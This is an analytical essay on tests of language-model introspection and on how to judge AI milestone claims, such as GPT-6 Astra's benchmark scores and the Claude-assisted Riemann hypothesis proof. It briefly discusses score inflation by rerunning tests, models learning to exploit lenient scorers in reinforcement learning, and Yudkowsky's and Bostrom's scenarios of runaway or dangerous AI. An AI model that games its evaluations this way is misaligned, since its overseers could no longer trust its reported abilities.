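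Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests require internal access, but for introspection they also want evidence that the model represents its state as its own, rather than merely reacting to it. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large. It might be very accurate, but it would be no more sophisticated than the laptop that slows down when it gets hot. Such a program meets the modest standard for self-access but not theirs, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of mechanism a model has.

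Singh and colleagues make a stronger case against experiments that lack even this internal access. In one, researchers calculated how strongly a model favoured its own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time when the task concerned its own knowledge. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial codes for two of the names involved, and it was right about 50% of the time. The names alone were therefore enough to predict most of what the model seemed to know about the conflict between its knowledge and the prompt.

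Another study suggests that noticing an injection may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered its activations while it read one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. A general tendency to say yes can't help on this task, and random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

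A linear probe trained to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations was right 98.3% of the time early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even on the untrained network, whose parameters were random, the probe reached 37.2%.

The injected pattern was four times as large as a typical activation and evidently left a trace that was easy to detect. Pretraining gave the model a way to use that trace in its answer, though Rubin and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses the same information as the probe. Success on this task therefore doesn't suggest that a model could also explain how it solved an equation or why it refused a request.

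### Do models that answer better know themselves better?

There is some evidence that more capable models do better on tests of self-knowledge. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best in his experiments. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model in Binder's study and had almost no advantage in predicting itself. Some general ability is necessary, since a model that can't understand a question about itself can't answer it.

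But Opus 4 and 4.1 are closely related, so they count for little more than one observation. Among the other Claude models, success at detecting injected thoughts did not correlate strongly with capability. Lindsey also points out that the models differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused their results to differ.

Comparisons within a single model are more informative because its size stays the same. In the OLMo results, more pretraining improved self-access, taking the model from chance to 89.6% at finding the altered sentence. The same pretraining presumably made it much better at answering questions in general, so the two abilities can grow together even if neither causes the other.

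Later training can teach a model to report injections more often when they occur than when they don't. Before its final training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to notice an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at each training stage to find when it began to tell the difference. The ability appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. Its detection rate was then about 10 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning on examples of good replies had not been enough to produce the ability.

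The earlier versions may still have had information about their internal states, since OLMo 3 could locate an altered sentence before any preference training. That training may mainly affect whether a model can use the information to answer a yes-or-no question about itself.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When researchers removed from Gemma the pattern of activity that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This is the clearest separation between detection and general ability, because the change should not have made Gemma better at chemistry or mathematics. Gemma's low score had partly reflected how it was trained to talk about itself.

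Binder's results also count against a close link between general capability and self-prediction. Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour raised the accuracy of those predictions by about 17 percentage points, apparently without teaching it anything new about the world.

Different kinds of self-knowledge don't seem to improve together. Binder's models got better at predicting short replies but not at most other tasks about themselves. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 relied most on different layers of the network for detecting injected thoughts and for judging whether a word was intentional. A model's score on one of these tests may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

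None of these experiments measures the link between exam scores and self-knowledge while controlling for both scale and training. As with the correlations between benchmarks, scale alone could make the two correlate. If exam scores and self-knowledge correlated at 0.6 across many models, and each correlated at 0.8 with scale, their partial correlation controlling for scale would be about −0.11. Among models of the same scale, higher exam scores would then not go with greater self-knowledge.

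An experiment would be more convincing than a correlation. Researchers could train some copies of one model on chemistry, some on predicting their own replies, and some on unrelated text, then test all of them on chemistry and on each kind of self-knowledge. If the copies trained on chemistry also became better at predicting their own mistakes on history questions, that would be evidence that learning to answer questions improves self-knowledge. If they improved only at chemistry, we could infer little about a model's self-knowledge from a high exam score.

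## How should a milestone demonstration be read?

A milestone demonstration is a public success on a task that people had thought would need human-level intelligence. Examples include Watson's win on *Jeopardy!* and several from the autumn of 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra's test results and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People tend to misread each success either as proof of everything that would go with it in a person or as a sign that the task never needed intelligence.

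In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could not hold a conversation. Two months later, a New York Times article suggested that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

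Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, including those in chess and Go. Redrawing it isn't always a mistake. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, because he saw that a program could play well without deep thought, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. His reason depended on how the program worked. "It's only calculating" is a much worse reason, because it applies to every computer program.

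### Five questions

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if we put the same questions to every demonstration:

1. What exactly was the system, including the model, the harness and any human help?
2. What did the test measure?
3. What narrower ability could have produced the result?
4. Did anyone name the test in advance?
5. What else should now be possible, and is it?

A milestone demonstration can reflect a narrower ability than people first assume. In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems, a well-known set of mathematical questions, and many people thought it had solved open problems. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, explains that the model had searched the web and found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bubeck later wrote that he had been excited about GPT-5's help in finding existing knowledge. That ability is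 useful, but much narrower than discovering a proof.

Naming a test in advance guards against selection. Suppose a company tries its model on 200 famous problems and announces the three it solves. Those three may have happened to suit the model. That explanation would be much less plausible if outsiders had picked one problem beforehand and the model had solved it.

The last question on the list turns a vague claim into a prediction. People who think a result shows general intelligence should be able to name an unrelated task that the system can now do, and skeptics should be able to name one that would change their minds if the system did it.

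### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Brockman of OpenAI spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he thought that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Soon afterwards, Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

It isn't always clear which system produced the result behind such a claim. Within days, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do. Even Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depends heavily on the harness.

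The measurements should also be read with care. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while OpenAI's published page gave 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, at different reasoning settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six. This raised the score by only 1.3 points, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, saw the changing figures as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest possible score.

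Two tests with the same name can also measure different things. OpenAI reported that Astra hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as facts, in 4.2% of cases on its internal tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies found a large improvement, but someone who saw only the 4.2% figure would trust the model much more than someone who saw only the 51% figure.

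Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Astra at first scored 61, level with Sol and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. A few days later, the firm announced version 4.3 of the index, with Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place at 53. Astra had not changed in the meantime, so its rank rose because the firm had revised the index.

The narrower ability that best explains the ARC-AGI-3 result is skill at small, self-contained puzzle games, perhaps with practice on similar ones. When ARC Prize released the games, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, repeated this after Astra's success, writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He was not changing the standard in response to the result, since ARC Prize had set this limit before any model came close.

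If Astra were generally intelligent, we would expect it to be good at office work as well as mathematics. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tests. More tellingly, Astra did worse than Sol in Artificial Analysis's tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. If a model gets better at advanced mathematics but worse at customer service, its improvement doesn't seem to come from one general ability.

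Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a system that could match an expert at everything he asked of it would be close to human level by most definitions.

### Tests that people proposed beforehand

AGI Society compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed, including the Turing test, a "coffee test" in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and an employment test in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Several of these tests have not been tried on Astra. The only evidence on the Turing test came from earlier GPT models.

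The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They published it at the end of 2024 as the terms of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
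- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help
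- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage regarded success on at least eight of the tasks on their list as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, and Marcus referred to the list when he responded to Huang. Its great advantage is that a sceptic and an optimist agreed on it before they knew the results. The tasks also involve very different kinds of work, so a single trick is unlikely to work for most of them.

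Astra has some relevant results. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, though they are much simpler than most video games. In OpenAI's announcement, a manager at Harvey, which makes legal software, praised Astra's legal work, but that is a customer's impression, not a count of invented cases. OpenAI says Astra formalised one very difficult proof, but the task on the list is to formalise arbitrary proofs. Nobody seems to have tested Astra on all ten tasks under agreed rules.

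The list is better for confirming general intelligence than for ruling it out. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did the other seven would still be one task short of passing. Almost everyone would fail, including most Nobel Prize winners, so failing wouldn't show that Astra is less general than a person.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily identified ones, have a real part of 1/2. Many mathematicians considered this the most important unsolved problem in their field.

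These zeros control how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate gives about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for one trillion can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes. A proof has to cover every possible size, so checking many cases isn't enough.

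Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. The kernel applies fixed rules of logic, so it works quite differently from a language model.

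A Lean check can still mislead if the code proves the wrong theorem. Someone could, for example, define "Riemann hypothesis" so that it covered only the zeros that mathematicians had already checked. The day after the announcement, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, published a joint statement that the proof was correct. The text, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), addresses four points:

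- **The statement.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors and got the same proof file.
- **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge's code proves.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

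Two of these checkers come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Jennifer Nielsen, a physics graduate student, claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely among people who distrust AI companies. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) that the experts think the proof has held up.

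So the evidence that the theorem is true is extremely strong. The checked result also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every proposed generalisation. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award it. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

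The checks don't measure understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who objects that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the code doesn't answer. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. These are fair complaints about the state of the work, but they don't make the proof any less likely to be correct.

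### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

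He gives one example. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between highly symmetric functions. Claude suggested using √X links for a count of primes up to X, or a thousand links for a count up to a million.

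Alpöge was in a better position than anyone to see who did what, but his account has limits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He described them from a summary that a machine had written, and warned that his description "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that makes Claude, and made his announcement the day after its shares began trading. (He says that a cynical reading of the timing is wrong.)

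Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes as a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement and an important stepping stone. The full system therefore included an expert mathematician, an internal version of Claude, Lean and its library, and published work by another company's model.

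An earlier attempt suggests how much the human help mattered. In August, Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis with little guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't resolve it but produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

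The comparison suggests that Alpöge's guidance was important, but too much else changed between August and November to be sure. OpenAI had published its stepping stone, and Anthropic may have improved the model. To separate these causes, researchers could give the November version of Claude everything that was public on 6 October and let it work alone. They could also give it only Alpöge's opening idea, or pair it with mathematicians who know less number theory.

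One narrower ability, finding published proofs, was behind the Erdős episode but can't explain this result, because no proof had been published. (Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had privately shared an unfinished proof, but it takes a completely different approach, and reviewers have since found possible problems in it.) Lucky guessing with a checker isn't a plausible explanation either. If a proof needed only 100 correct choices with ten options each, blind guessing would succeed once in 10^100 attempts. Claude must have been very good at proposing steps, but it could have this ability and still be bad at most things unrelated to proofs.

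### A warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in his reply to Karnofsky that answering systems wouldn't stay simple tools, gave the most alarming interpretation of the proof. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. People could suspect that AI's earlier results came from famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but he thinks they can't explain this one that way.

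He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, a level not yet high enough for weapons.

The result surprised forecasters. A week earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a proof in about 2035. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. Anyone who held such views should now expect faster progress in mathematics. But these forecasts did not cover what else an AI that found a proof would be able to do.

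The claim that people named the test in advance is partly right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to settle the Riemann hypothesis. He used the example to show that a very powerful system could be dangerous even with a harmless-sounding goal, not to propose the proof as a measure of a system's power.

Understanding AI replies that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This weakens the comparison with uranium. A plant that has enriched uranium to 15% has already done most of the work needed to make weapons-grade material, and can do the rest with the same machines. Nobody knows whether AI that can produce proofs has likewise come most of the way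 to doing AI research, or whether the same methods can take it the rest of the way.

### Superintelligence

On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up its own development. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence.

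One proof is far too little to show superintelligence if the word means surpassing people at nearly everything. Musk has a case if it means doing one important thing better than any person, but that definition would also cover a pocket calculator. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work, made the claim more carefully, arguing that AI no longer lacks intelligence and that the remaining obstacles in other fields are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. We could test this by giving a model the knowledge and equipment of a good biology laboratory and comparing its progress with that of the scientists there.

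VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) treats the month's results as a threshold but rejects the idea of a singularity beyond human control, noting that people still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the machines' output.

LeCun replied sarcastically to Musk that he had just learned that "we have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that can drive anywhere and in all conditions without a human driver. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't come close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

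NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes several replies from other users. One was that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Another was that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people, however people define "level 5". A third compared LeCun to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

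The point about 17 years is right, and it matches Chollet's view that a fair comparison has to count all of a learner's earlier experience, but very little of that experience was driving. LeCun could answer that people turn general experience of the world into a new skill within hours, which he thinks machines can't do. The existing cars are good evidence that machines can drive, but most of them work only in chosen areas, so they don't meet his standard.

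LeCun's argument works well against Musk, because one important exception refutes a claim to surpass people at everything. It applies much less to Claude, because companies build self-driving cars with other systems, and nobody has given this version of Claude a car and 20 hours of lessons. A driving system's failures aren't evidence about Claude, just as the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's internal model isn't evidence about Astra.

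### A collaboration

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but complains that many people think AI did it alone. He says a brilliant mathematician guided the whole process over months, and believes current AI couldn't have found the proof without the mathematician. He argues that if AGI had arrived, the human wouldn't have been necessary.

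Marcus is right about the first point, and several mathematicians agree with him. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The August attempt is also consistent with Marcus's point. But Alpöge himself gives Claude most of the credit for the final stages, and people with far less training are also getting results. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old who used AI on her laptop to settle some smaller conjectures. For those problems, at least, the human partner didn't have to be one of the world's best mathematicians.

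His argument about AGI is weaker. Almost everyone is generally intelligent, yet no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone in 167 years. A system could match people in all their abilities and still need Alpöge's help with this problem. Needing help would be evidence against superintelligence, but it is almost no evidence about whether a system has reached human level. The better reason to doubt that the proof shows AGI is that it is a single result in one field.

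Marcus also describes the proof as 250,000 pages long and therefore hardly elegant. That figure comes from Alpöge, who said a machine-written draft had exceeded it but, according to IBTimes Australia, later apologised for a joke about the number. The 17 million lines of code are enough to support Marcus's complaint without the page count.

### Answers that no machine can check

Lean let Alpöge and Claude check any step as often as they liked, with almost no risk of accepting a mistake, which few kinds of work allow.

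Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 1% of them are right. A perfect checker accepts those 10 and rejects the rest. Suppose instead that the only judge is an expert who recognises every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The expert accepts the 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 17% chance of being right. The system is equally good in both cases, and the expert is a fairly good judge. More attempts wouldn't raise that chance, because they would add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion.

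The same problem affects reinforcement learning. If the scorer accepts some bad answers, the model can learn to produce more of them. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs without this problem, but not on millions of business strategies.

There is good reason to expect faster progress where machines can check the answers, but that progress may spread to other areas. Training on proofs might also teach a model to plan, notice its mistakes and abandon bad ideas, which would help with almost any task. Nobody seems to have measured this transfer directly.

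The Riemann project allows a small comparison between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Claude helped produce a proof that passed every automatic check. But when Alpöge had a machine write the argument out for people to read, he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. No program can check whether an explanation makes sense to a reader, so the poor write-up is what we would expect if success on checkable work didn't carry over to other work. However, any writer might fail to explain an argument of this size clearly on a first attempt.

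This could easily be turned into a proper test. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers had begun working on shorter versions of the proof by late November. Claude could write its own explanation, and number theorists could compare it with the best human one without knowing which was which. If they learned as much from Claude's, that would be some evidence that its skill extends to work that machines can't check.

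AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can test within hours whether a change makes a model train faster, but it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore most plausible if the work that can be checked quickly is enough to speed up AI research as a whole.
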